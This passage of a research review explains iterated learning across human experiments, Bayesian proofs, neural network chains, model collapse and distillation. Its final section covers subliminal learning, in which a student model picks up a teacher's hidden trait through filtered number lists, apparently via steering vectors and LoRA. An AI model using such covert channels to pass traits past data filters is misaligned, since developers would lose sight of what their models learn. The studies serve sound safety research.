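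Kirby says the researchers had expected compositional languages to emerge, as they had in the simulations. In retrospect, he finds the result unsurprising, because the easiest language to learn has one word for everything and nothing in the experiment penalised ambiguity.

Limited data pushed these chains towards general rules, but the rules made the languages less useful for telling pictures apart. The error measure could not show this loss because it compared each participant only with the one before. By the end of a chain, people were copying their immediate teacher almost perfectly, although most of the original distinctions had gone. A developer who distils several models in a row could miss a similar loss by checking each student only against its own teacher.

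Whether the loss matters depends on what the language is for. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". On that reading, the language left out a feature its speakers didn't care about, so it was not ambiguous.

### Removing the ambiguous words

Kirby and colleagues then ran four more chains with one change. Whenever a label in the training data applied to several pictures, they kept one of those pictures at random and withheld the rest. Participants could still give the same label to many pictures, but the next participant would see it only once. Participants did not know about this filter.

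These chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 distinct words. The error fell by 0.43 and the structure score rose by 6.8. By the ninth participant in one chain, every label except "renana", for a bouncing red circle, had three parts, for colour, shape and movement in that order. The general pattern was in place by the sixth participant and lasted to the end, although individual parts changed.

A language like this needs only nine parts to make 27 labels. Each part occurs in the labels of nine pictures, so the chance that a participant never sees it is 0.015%, the same as for "tuge". Reusable parts therefore get through the bottleneck as reliably as very general words, and they still distinguish the pictures.

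The filter reduced ambiguity but did not remove it, since two of the four chains ended with only 12 labels for 27 pictures. The gain in structure also varied widely between chains, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The experiment is good evidence that reusable parts can emerge without anyone designing them, but four chains are too few to estimate how often this happens.

One objection is that the result depended on the experimenters removing ambiguous words, which nobody does to the speech that children hear. Kirby and colleagues answer that this filter stands in for the need to communicate, because an ambiguous word often fails to convey what the speaker means.

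### Replacing the filter with a need to communicate

Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) tested this answer directly in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*. Two people learned the same random labels for a set of images, which combined three shapes with four textures. They then played a game in which they took turns sending a label and picking the right image from several. One partner's most recent labels became the training data for the next pair.

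Compositional languages emerged in these chains without a filter. A label might begin with a part for the shape and end with a part for the texture, or the reverse. In another condition, the same two people kept playing with no new learners, and their random language barely changed. It already had a different label for every image, and they never had to teach it to anyone.

The 2015 experiment varied whether new learners joined, so the comparison with chains that had no need to communicate comes from the 2008 experiment:

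| Experiment | New learners | Pressure against ambiguity | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, without the filter | Yes | None | A few words, each for many pictures |
| 2008, with the filter | Yes | The filter | Labels with reusable parts |
| 2015, chain of pairs | Yes | Communication | Labels with reusable parts |
| 2015, same pair throughout | No | Communication | A separate, unstructured label for each image |

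A bottleneck alone favours whatever is easy to learn, which can mean losing distinctions. Reusable parts appeared when something also penalised that loss. Kirby and colleagues describe a trade-off between compressibility, which learning encourages, and expressivity, which communication encourages.

Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) dispute that compositional languages need new generations of learners to emerge. They had groups of four people communicate in changing pairs, and compositional languages emerged within a single generation. Their experiment included other features that favour simpler languages, such as having several partners. A chain of new learners is therefore only one way to create a pressure for simplicity, and the trade-off may still hold.

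The participants also already spoke compositional languages and may have imposed that structure on the alien one. Kirby and colleagues argue that native language can't be the whole explanation, because similar participants produced ambiguous words without the filter and reusable parts with it. The 2015 study also simulated learners that had no native language. They preferred languages with short descriptions, as in the description-length argument, and when communicating they avoided labels that would not single out the right meaning. Compositional languages emerged only with both learning and communication. Learning alone led to one word for everything, and communication alone led to an unrelated label for each meaning. A general preference for simplicity is therefore a sufficient explanation, but the human participants may also have drawn on the languages they knew.

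Evidence from a task without words weakens the objection. In an experiment that Kirby reviews, each participant watched 60 sequences of 12 coloured lights and reproduced each one immediately. The next participant had to copy these reproductions. Nothing suggested that the sequences were related, yet over the chain they came to share recurring chunks and became easier to copy. New participants found sequences drawn from different chains harder to copy than sequences drawn from a single chain, so each chain had evidently developed its own system.

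Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, criticise many computational models in this field for treating meaning as a fixed mapping between signals and things. Human conversation also influences what people do, and much of language does not refer to an object, so such a mapping limits what the models can explain about human language. The criticism matters less for distillation, where developers train a student to map inputs to outputs.

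### Why a chain of ideal learners returns to its prior

These experiments can't separate the effect of the chain from the effect of the learners' own biases, because nobody knows exactly what those biases are. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, solve this by studying ideal learners whose biases are explicit. Each learner has a prior $P(h)$, the probability it gives to a language $h$ before it sees any data. The prior covers everything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and earlier experience. After seeing data $d$, the learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, its updated probability for each language:

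$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner then has to choose one language to speak. Suppose it samples from the posterior, so it picks a language with a posterior probability of 80% 80% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish prove that a chain of such learners, all with the same prior, ends up speaking each language with exactly its prior probability. The amount of data each learner sees does not affect this result.

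The core of the proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability of each language already equals its prior. The probability that the next learner chooses language $h'$ is then

$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d) \sum_h P(d \mid h)P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h')P(h') = P(h').$$

The inner sum is the overall probability of the data. Bayes' rule gives the next step, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one language add up to 1. Therefore, once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It reaches the prior from any starting point if it can eventually get from every language to every other and doesn't cycle between them. If two languages never produced the same data and speakers never made mistakes, the chain would keep its first language forever.

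A chain with two languages, A and B, shows the theorem at work. Let A have a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3, and let each learner make one observation, which points to the previous learner's language with probability 0.9. If the observation points to A, the posterior for A is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. If it points to B, the posterior for A is 0.07/0.34, or about 0.206. The chance that the next learner chooses A is then

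$$\text{after a speaker of A:}\quad 0.9 \times 0.955 + 0.1 \times 0.206 \approx 0.88,$$

$$\text{after a speaker of B:}\quad 0.1 \times 0.955 + 0.9 \times 0.206 \approx 0.28.$$

Along the chain, the probability $p$ of speaking A settles where switches away from A are as frequent as switches to A, so $0.12\,p = 0.28\,(1-p)$. This gives $p = 0.7$, which is the prior.

| Number of learners since the first speaker | Chance of A if the first speaker used A | Chance of A if the first speaker used B |
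|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 76% | 55% |
| 5 | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

Only the first learner hears the first speaker, while the prior affects every learner, but the first speaker's language still matters in a short chain. If each observation is right with probability only 0.6, the chance of A after one learner is already 71% if the first speaker used A and 68% if not, and it settles at 70%. For learners who sample, a tighter bottleneck makes the chain reach the prior sooner but doesn't change the final distribution.

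Griffiths and Kalish found the same in a simulation with 4 compositional languages and 256 holistic ones. The compositional languages were common when the prior gave them a total probability of 50% and rare when it gave them 1%. Showing each learner more examples made individual languages last longer but did not change how common each kind was in the long run, so the bottleneck created no structure that the prior didn't already favour.

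### How choosing the likeliest language exaggerates a bias

The result changes if learners always choose the language with the highest posterior probability. When observations are right with probability 0.9, the evidence outweighs the prior, so every learner follows the observation. Mistakes are then equally common in both directions, and the chain settles at 50%.

When observations are right with probability 0.6, the prior determines the choice instead. Even if the observation points to B, A is still more likely, because $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$ is more than $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Every learner therefore chooses A.

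| Chance that an observation is right | Final share of A if learners sample | Final share of A if learners choose the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 100% |

The bottleneck now affects where the chain ends. If each learner has five observations instead of one, each right with probability 0.6, the final share of A falls from 100% to 88%.

A learner who always chooses the most likely language exaggerates a bias, because a small lead has the same effect as a large one. Suppose the prior for A is 0.51, half of all observations fit both languages equally well, and the rest indicate the speaker's language correctly with probability 0.9. When an observation fits both, this learner always chooses A, while a learner who sampled would choose it 51% of the time. A speaker of B is followed by a speaker of A with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, and the reverse happens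 with probability 0.05. In the long run, about 92% of the speakers in the chain therefore use A. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, any prior between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same result.

So the languages at the end of such a chain can show which option the learners preferred, but not how strongly. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the same point about human languages, in which a nearly universal feature may come from a weak bias in learning. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes similar results from two experiments with people, in which an invented language varied unpredictably at the start. The variation gradually disappeared as the language passed down each chain, although each learner was only weakly biased against it.

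Researchers don't yet know whether real learners sample a language or choose the likeliest one. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often choose options in proportion to their probability, as they would if they were sampling. But the learners in many earlier simulations, including those that looked for the shortest description, in effect chose the likeliest language. Neural networks that learn by gradient descent can do the same, so there is some reason to expect chains of networks to exaggerate weak biases too.

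The theorem also assumes that all learners share a prior and know how likely each language is to produce any given data. Griffiths and Kalish extend it to a large population in which everyone learns from one randomly chosen member, but they still assume a shared prior. Kirby reports that in most variants of the model, the prior influences the final mix of languages but does not match it exactly.

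The result of the worked example changes if learners have different priors. Suppose learners who sample take turns, one with a prior of 0.7 for A and the next with 0.3, and observations are still right with probability 0.9. In the long run, the learners who favour A speak it 55% of the time and the others speak it 45% of the time, so neither group's language use matches its prior. A distillation chain that mixes model families could behave like this, because each family may find different rules easy to learn.

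## Do neural networks become more regular when they teach each other in a chain?

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts where a chain of ideal learners will end up, but only if we know their prior. A neural network has no explicit prior. What it learns easily depends on its architecture, starting weights and training time. So researchers have had to run chains of networks, or solve the equations for very simple ones. Each generation is a round of distillation, because a new network learns from the outputs of the previous one.

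The transmission bottleneck varies across these experiments. People in the alien-language chains saw labels for only some of the pictures. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* that most deep-learning versions instead limit how much a learner can learn from each example. Other versions give the learner all the information but stop its training early.

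| Limit | What each learner gets | Counterpart in distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples | The teacher's answers for only some inputs | A small transfer set |
| Fewer training steps | All the answers, but too little time to learn them | Stopping training early |
| A narrow channel | Limited information about each answer | Hard labels instead of soft labels |

A learner with too few examples has to guess the missing answers. With too few training steps, it has had access to every answer but has not learned them all. With too little capacity, it may not fit the answers however long it trains.

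### A chain simple enough to solve

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, worked out what happens when each learner has too few training steps. Their simplest learner is a shallow linear network, which multiplies its input by a single matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a certain strength. In a small dataset about living things, one pattern might link every item to "grows", another might separate animals (which move) from plants (which have roots), and weaker ones might pick out individual species.

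Each network trains on all of its predecessor's outputs but stops before it has fully learned them. The patterns stay the same down the chain, and only their strengths change. If $\pi_G$ is the strength of a pattern after generation $G$, then

$$\pi_G = \pi_{G-1}\,(1 - e^{-k}) + \pi_0\, e^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\delta t}{\tau}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the small strength every new network starts with, $t$ is the training time and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The number $\delta$ measures how much the inputs vary in the direction the pattern uses.

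Since $\pi_0$ is tiny, each generation multiplies the strength by roughly $1 - e^{-k}$. A pattern with $k = 2$ keeps about 86% of its strength after one generation and 23% after ten, while one with $k = 0.5$ keeps 39% after one and less than 0.01% after ten. Both decay towards $\pi_0$, so the chain eventually loses the whole language. Jarvis and colleagues compare this to the Bayesian result that a chain returns to its prior, with the small starting weights acting as the prior.

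### How depth protects strong patterns

A second matrix doesn't let a linear network represent anything new, but it changes how the network learns. A pattern's strength is now the product of two weights, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. When both are near zero, learning is very slow. It then speeds up sharply and levels off as the pattern reaches full strength. Strong patterns take off first, so the network learns in stages. The recursion becomes

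$$\pi_G = \frac{\pi_{G-1}}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\pi_{G-1}}{\pi_0} - 1\right) e^{-2\delta \pi_{G-1} t/\tau}}.$$

The exponent now includes the pattern's own strength, so a pattern that weakens in one generation is harder to learn in the next, and its decline accelerates.

Suppose one pattern has a strength of 1 and another 0.5, with $\pi_0 = 0.001$, $\delta = 1$ and $t/\tau = 8$. The table compares them with the two shallow patterns above, ignoring $\pi_0$ for the shallow ones:

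| Generation | Shallow, $k = 2$ | Shallow, $k = 0.5$ | Deep, strong pattern | Deep, weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 100% | 86% |
| 2 | 75% | 15% | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 65% | 6% | 100% | 16% |
| 5 | 48% | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 23% | under 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

By the fifth generation, the deep network has lost the weak pattern (the remaining 0.2% is just the starting strength) and kept the strong one almost intact. By the same formula, the strong pattern loses about 0.01% per generation at first and would also collapse after several hundred generations. Longer training in each generation would postpone this collapse.

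Jarvis and colleagues checked their equations in simulations with a dataset of eight objects. After ten generations, a deep network had lost the weakest group of patterns and kept the two stronger groups unchanged, while a shallow network had lost part of every group but none completely. They also calculated the depth that separates patterns most efficiently, which is about 15 layers for a starting strength of 0.001.

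Their conclusion that linear networks need depth for iterated learning to keep useful distinctions is slightly too strong. A shallow network with $k = 10$ for one pattern and $k = 0.5$ for another would also keep the first and lose the second. But which patterns survived would then depend on how much the inputs vary, not on how strongly the data link inputs to outputs.

### Regularities that a chain can't find

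In the simulated dataset, each object had three yes-or-no features, and its label described two of them and included a unique name. Jarvis and colleagues prove that in all datasets of this kind, the strongest patterns connect the features to their descriptions. A long enough chain can therefore keep those patterns and lose the rest. The names stop being unique, so two objects that differ only in the third feature end up with the same label, and the eight objects share four labels. The resulting language is compositional but has lost some of the original's distinctions.

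The chain can't remove irrelevant inputs, because it only changes the outputs. Each object in the dataset also came with an identifying number. A network at the end of the chain still uses these numbers to work out the descriptions, although the features alone would be enough, so it can mislabel a new object. This dependence shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. A network with separate modules can avoid it, but someone has to know in advance how to divide the modules.

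In distillation, several generations of students could therefore produce steadily more regular answers and still rely on an input that should not affect them. The chain also cannot create regularity that was not already present in the first generation's data.

### Networks that invent a code

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, so researchers have mostly tested them in communication games. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) used a game with 64 objects, each with two attributes that could each take eight values. A speaker network described one object in a short string of symbols, which a listener network used to pick that object from several candidates.

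At the start of each generation, the researchers reset both networks to random weights. They trained the new speaker briefly on its predecessor's messages and the new listener on the speaker's messages. The pair then practised the game together, which discouraged ambiguous messages, as communication did in the human chains. Finally, the speaker produced messages for the next generation.

To measure how compositional a code was, they calculated its topographic similarity, the same correlation between differences in meaning and differences in wording that the alien-language experiments used. A perfectly compositional code scores 1. After 80 generations, the result depended strongly on how long each new speaker had trained on the old messages:

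| Training steps for each new speaker | Average similarity over the last ten generations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.84 |

With too few steps, the speaker learned almost nothing from its predecessor, so each generation had to start again. With too many, it copied the old code, including its irregularities. With an intermediate number, the speaker's code was more regular than the one it was learning. Ren and colleagues observed this directly when a network learned an unstructured code. The similarity of its messages first rose above that of its training data, then fell back as the network learned the irregular cases.

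More regular codes also worked better for new objects. When 8 of the 64 objects were kept out of training, pairs at the end of the chain identified those objects 84.7% of the time, compared with 13.6% for pairs trained without resets. Both groups did equally well on the objects they had trained on. With 32 objects held out, the figures were 55.8% and 10.2%.

### Weaker results in larger games

In *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks*, Perkins (2021) found a much smaller effect. In the simplest version, each network learned only to reproduce its predecessor's messages, and nearly all meanings ended up with the same message. Withholding duplicate messages, which had prevented this in the human experiments, barely helped. Perkins then gave each learner a second network that had to recover the meaning from the message.

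This prevented the collapse, and chains of a few generations became somewhat more compositional than networks trained without a chain:

| Task | Similarity without a chain | Similarity with a chain | Accuracy on new combinations without a chain | Accuracy on new combinations with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, 33 values each | 0.23 | 0.30 | 97% | 98% |
| Five attributes, 10 values each | 0.22 | 0.28 | 97% | 56% |
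| Images of three coloured shapes | 0.04 | 0.19 | 18% | 23% |

In the task with five attributes, the messages became more regular, but accuracy on new combinations fell sharply. Perkins suggests that the speaking network may have become more compositional while the listening network became less so. Accuracy also fell in a version of this task where the networks exchanged discrete symbols. In the image tasks, the gains levelled off after two or three generations, and results varied widely between runs.

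The two studies differ in the size of the game, the number of generations and the training method, so we can't tell from them why one effect was so much larger. Together, they show that learning from one another is not enough to make networks reliably compositional.

Elberg and colleagues tried a tighter channel. Their speaker described an image from Shapes3D, a collection of simple coloured scenes, and their listener reconstructed it. In the usual method, each new speaker copies the old speaker's messages. This raised similarity only from 0.244 without a chain to 0.257. When the new speaker instead only had to find a message that led the old listener to the same final image, similarity reached 0.283. Two further training changes raised it to 0.292.

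One of those changes required the listener to attempt a reconstruction after every symbol. Without a chain, this change alone gave a score of 0.270. A better-designed task therefore did more for compositionality than standard iterated learning. On MPI3D, a set of robot arm images, the score was 0.133 without a chain, 0.135 with copied messages and 0.156 with the same final image as the target.

### Repeated self-distillation

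Self-distillation can also be repeated, so that each student teaches the next. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) reports a proof that, for a simple model, this repetition limits the number of "active bases", the basis functions, or building blocks, that contribute to what the model has learned. With fewer of them, the model has to reuse the same ones for more inputs.

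Ridge regression, which fits data while penalising large weights, shows why this can help at first and do harm later. Each round of distillation multiplies a basis function's coefficient by $d/(d+c)$, where $d$ measures how much the data vary along that function and $c$ is the penalty strength. This factor is always below 1, so the coefficients shrink geometrically, as the patterns did in the shallow linear chain.

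Suppose the data contain a real pattern with a coefficient of 1 and some noise with a coefficient of 0.5. Each round keeps 90% of the pattern and 50% of the noise, and the true coefficient for the noise is 0. The squared error after $n$ rounds is then

$$(1 - 0.9^n)^2 + (0.5 \times 0.5^n)^2.$$

| Rounds | Pattern | Noise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 (first model) | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
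| 2 (first student) | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.35 | under 0.01 | 0.42 |

The first student is better than its teacher because it has lost more noise than pattern. After that, little noise is left, and each further round mostly weakens the real pattern. The best number of rounds depends on how much noise there was, which a developer may not know.

The 2023 experiments suggest that this kind of regularisation isn't enough for compositional generalisation. Ren and colleagues trained image networks to predict a quantity that depended on an object's size and on several colours in the scene, then tested them on new combinations. They tried repeated imitation and simplicial embeddings, a layer that forces the network to represent an image as a set of nearly discrete choices. Neither method alone improved on ordinary training, but combining them improved the results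 considerably.

The researchers attribute this to how the student learned from those choices. Each time an image came up in training, the teacher drew a label at random from its probabilities. When the teacher was confident, the student kept getting the same label and learned it quickly. When the teacher was unsure, the label kept changing, so the student learned only labels that fitted what it already knew. Always using the teacher's most likely label worked substantially worse.

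On a real task, predicting whether molecules act against HIV, the embeddings alone provided most of the gain. With one type of network, the test score (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) rose from 76.3 to 78.4 with the embeddings, and to 79.1 when repeated imitation was added.

### Model collapse as a chain of learners

A language model that trains on text from earlier models tends to lose rare words and constructions and produce less varied text, a problem known as model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether iterated learning explains which parts of language disappear. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and started from 50,000 human-written passages. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them. They ran ten generations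 with five random seeds.

The table shows their five predictions and the results for LLaMA-2:

| Prediction | Result after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its diversity and the most common quarter kept 88% |
| Word forms become more regular | The share of regular English verb forms rose from 62% to 87% |
| Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappear before basic sentence structures | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
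| Compositionality rises and then falls | It went from 0.41 to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 |
| The distribution of word frequencies narrows | The exponent that describes it fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

Guo and colleagues report that all five predictions held for both models. They also found increasing regularity in German and Turkish. Some of the new regular forms were mistakes, because the models had learned more general rules than English follows. By the third generation, the model had begun to write "wringed" instead of "wrung", while common irregular forms such as "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

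Several of these results would also fit other explanations. The researchers say that ordinary model collapse predicts increasing regularity and narrower word use. Their text generation method also excluded some of the least likely words at every step, which would make rare forms disappear even if each student copied its data perfectly. A lower exponent means word frequencies are more even, which is not clear evidence of a narrower vocabulary.

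The researchers believe that only iterated learning predicts this rise and fall in compositionality. To test whether the early rise came only from removing irregularities in the human text, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already as regular as possible. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before it fell to 0.33. The fall is convincing, but a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence that the early rise had another cause.

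In another test, a larger language model scored every passage on whether a reader could answer questions about it, whether it was consistent and whether it survived summarising. Keeping the best 70% held compositionality at 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 when a random 70% was kept. Guo and colleagues compare this filter to the need to communicate in human chains. But the filter also adds a stronger model's judgement in every generation, so the benefit may not come from communication itself.

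These results seem to conflict with the linear analysis, in which a chain of networks trained on generated data can settle on a structured language. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge the contrast with model collapse and say their theory needs to be extended to nonlinear networks and more realistic data. Each network in their chain also passes on its exact outputs for every input, while a language model passes on a random sample of text.

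### Mixing in the original data

A developer can interrupt the decline by keeping some of the original data in every generation. In the shallow linear chain, suppose that a share $m$ of each network's training targets come from the original data and the rest from its predecessor. If each generation keeps a fraction $f$ of a pattern's strength, the pattern no longer fades away. It settles at this share of its original strength:

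$$\frac{fm}{1 - f(1-m)}$$

| Share of original data | Pattern that keeps 86% per generation | Pattern that keeps 39% per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | fades out | fades out |
| 10% | 39% | 6% |
| 50% | 76% | 24% |

Even a little original data prevents total collapse here, but weak patterns still degrade more than strong ones. Experiments with larger models suggest the same. Guo and colleagues did not test whether accumulating real and generated data prevents collapse, but they cite 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which it did. Ordinary distillation often has a similar safeguard, because developers can train the student on true labels as well as the teacher's outputs.

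### How much changes in a single step

Most distilled students are one generation from their teacher, and in these experiments one generation usually changes little. In the LLaMA-2 chain, the share of regular English verb forms rose from 62% to 64% after the first generation, and compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.43. An evaluation of that first student could easily have missed both changes.

Jarvis and colleagues prove that stopping one network's training early can't always produce the same result as a chain. In their worked example with two deep patterns, the weak pattern has already reached 39% of its full strength by the time the strong one reaches 99%, so no stopping point lets the network learn the strong pattern fully without learning some of the weak one. In a chain, the gap between them widens over several generations until the weak pattern is gone.

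Another difference is that networks in most of these games start from random weights, while a distilled language model usually starts with extensive knowledge. The results of a chain are therefore better evidence of the direction in which students tend to shift than of how much any one student will shift.

A student with too little capacity is an exception, because it can lose patterns in the first generation. The analysis of deep linear networks assumes that the hidden layer is wide enough to hold every pattern. If it is narrower, the network learns only as many patterns as it has hidden units, starting with the strongest, however long it trains. The missing patterns can include a weak one that the developer wanted to keep.

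## How can meaningless data carry a teacher's trait?

A student can acquire a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) to make the teacher love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides a list of numbers. A student that started from the same base model and trained on the remaining lists, without the instruction, also came to prefer owls.

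*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) later filtered the lists more strictly, using a second language model to remove those with possible hidden references, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives. After training on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with 7 billion parameters named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time on average, up from 2.0%. This student was trained only on the numbers the teacher had written, whereas the students that recovered memorised answers were trained on soft labels.

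### The instruction as a direction

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Let $h(s, x)$ be the activations at one layer just before the model answers prompt $x$ under system prompt $s$. The researchers measured two average differences over many number prompts:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = E_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

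$$v_{\text{student}} = E_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

The teacher vector is the shift that the instruction causes, and the student vector is the shift that training causes. Either can serve as a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

For every trait tested, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training, while for students of a neutral teacher it stayed at about 0.1. All the vectors had much in common because they came from number prompts. After the researchers subtracted the part shared by all traits, matching pairs remained similar and mismatched pairs were mostly unrelated.

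Similar directions could still be a side effect of training, so Blank and colleagues tested this by adding and removing the vectors. They ran the tests with instructed teachers, then with a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers to prefer cats. That teacher's students named cats 19.2% of the time.

| Test | Instructed teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector to the base model while it writes the lists | Students acquire the trait | Students acquire 50% of the preference |
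| Remove the teacher vector while the teacher writes the lists | Nearly all of the effect disappears | No transfer |
| Add the student vector to the base model during the test | The trait appears | 58% of the preference appears |
| Remove the student vector from the trained student | More than half of the effect disappears | More than 80% disappears |

These results are good evidence that the vectors cause much of the transfer, but not all of it. The researchers chose the vector's layer and strength separately for different tests, which may make the vectors look more powerful than they would at one fixed setting. In another measurement, adding the teacher vector to the base model improved its predictions of the teacher's number lists only 32% as much as giving it the cat instruction did. This one vector therefore accounts for less than half of the instruction's effect on the numbers.

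### Why some traits don't transfer

A steering vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student can match those numbers by learning the same vector, which also makes it prefer cats.

Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random vectors when the teacher was steered by them while writing its lists. A random vector has no meaning, so learning it produces no recognisable trait. For the same reason, a trait should not transfer if adding its teacher vector to the base model doesn't produce the trait there. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect on the base model correlated with the student's later preference at 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect and students acquired no preference. Peacocks seemed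 to be an exception because students showed no preference for them after two passes through the data, but the preference had appeared by the tenth.

A vector's side effects on numbers depend on one model's exact weights, so a different model is unlikely to associate the same numbers with cats. When the researchers trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's lists, no model's preference for cats rose by more than 0.7 percentage points.

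### Does a restricted update favour one general shift?

Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's trait transferred when they trained students with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser, but not when they used full fine-tuning or plain gradient descent. A small example suggests why both LoRA and the adaptive optimiser might matter.

Suppose a model has an internal quantity $s$, which is zero in the base model. Each unit of $s$ adds 2 to the log-odds of naming cats and 0.1 to the log-odds of writing a 7 rather than a 4. The base model names cats 2% of the time and writes 7 half the time. An instruction to love cats raises the teacher's $s$ to 2, so the teacher writes 7 about 55% of the time. A student that can change only $s$ has to raise it to 2 to write 7 as often as the teacher does, and it then names cats 53% of the time.

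Suppose the student has another parameter, $b$, which adds directly to the log-odds of writing 7 and affects nothing else. Any combination with $0.1s + b = 0.2$ matches the teacher's numbers. Plain gradient descent mostly changes $b$, because changing $b$ affects the numbers ten times as much as changing $s$ by the same amount. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam scales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient, so at first it changes both by about the same amount.

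| What the student can change | Optimiser | Final $s$ | Names cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $s$ | Either | 2.00 | 53% |
| $s$ and $b$ | Plain gradient descent | 0.02 | 2.1% |
| $s$ and $b$ | Equal steps for both | 0.18 | 2.9% |

A student with fewer ways to fit the numbers relies more on the shift that also affects its preferences. LoRA similarly restricts an update. At rank 1, the update to a weight matrix adds $u\,(a \cdot x)$ to its output for input $x$, where $u$ and $a$ are learned vectors. The direction $u$ is fixed, but the size of the shift depends on $x$, so the shift need not apply to every input.

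*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the rank. The table shows how often a Qwen student's answers contained the teacher's animal:

| Animal | Before training | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 15.4% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
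| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Transfer declined at high ranks and was absent under full fine-tuning, which fits the idea that a restricted update favours a shared shift. The weak transfer at rank 1 doesn't fit this idea, unless such an update is also too small to learn the numbers well. At ranks below 64, the strongest direction in each learned update reproduced most of the effect by itself.

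However, the effect of that direction depended on the prompt. Students trained under Qwen's default system prompt mostly lost the trait under a different one. Applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt recovered most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except at that word produced very little. The students had evidently learned a shift that depended on a familiar cue. This dependence offers little protection in practice, because a default prompt is usually present when people use the model.

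A more direct test is to let the student learn only one constant shift. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) froze the model's weights and trained a single vector, added at one layer, on the teacher's numbers. This transferred the trait better than LoRA did when the teacher had also been steered with a vector. It failed when the teacher had been given an instruction instead, although LoRA students trained on the same data acquired the trait. Hadley and Gultepe point out that an instruction changes the activations at every layer, which one vector may not be able to imitate.

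This limits Blank and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it, because the two studies used mostly different models, and a vector can carry much of a trait even when a vector alone isn't enough to learn that trait from the data. This is still evidence against the idea that the most restricted update is the most likely to pick up a trait.

When Blank and colleagues steered teachers towards traits such as talking like a pirate, fully fine-tuned students also acquired the traits, though less often than LoRA students. The fully fine-tuned students were trained with a tenth of LoRA's learning rate and three passes through the data instead of ten, so the difference may not come from capacity. A better experiment would vary the LoRA rank while matching how well students fit the numbers and how far they move from the base model. It would then measure whether the learned shift stays the same across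 unrelated prompts. If restricting the rank is the cause, lower ranks should produce a more uniform shift and a stronger trait.

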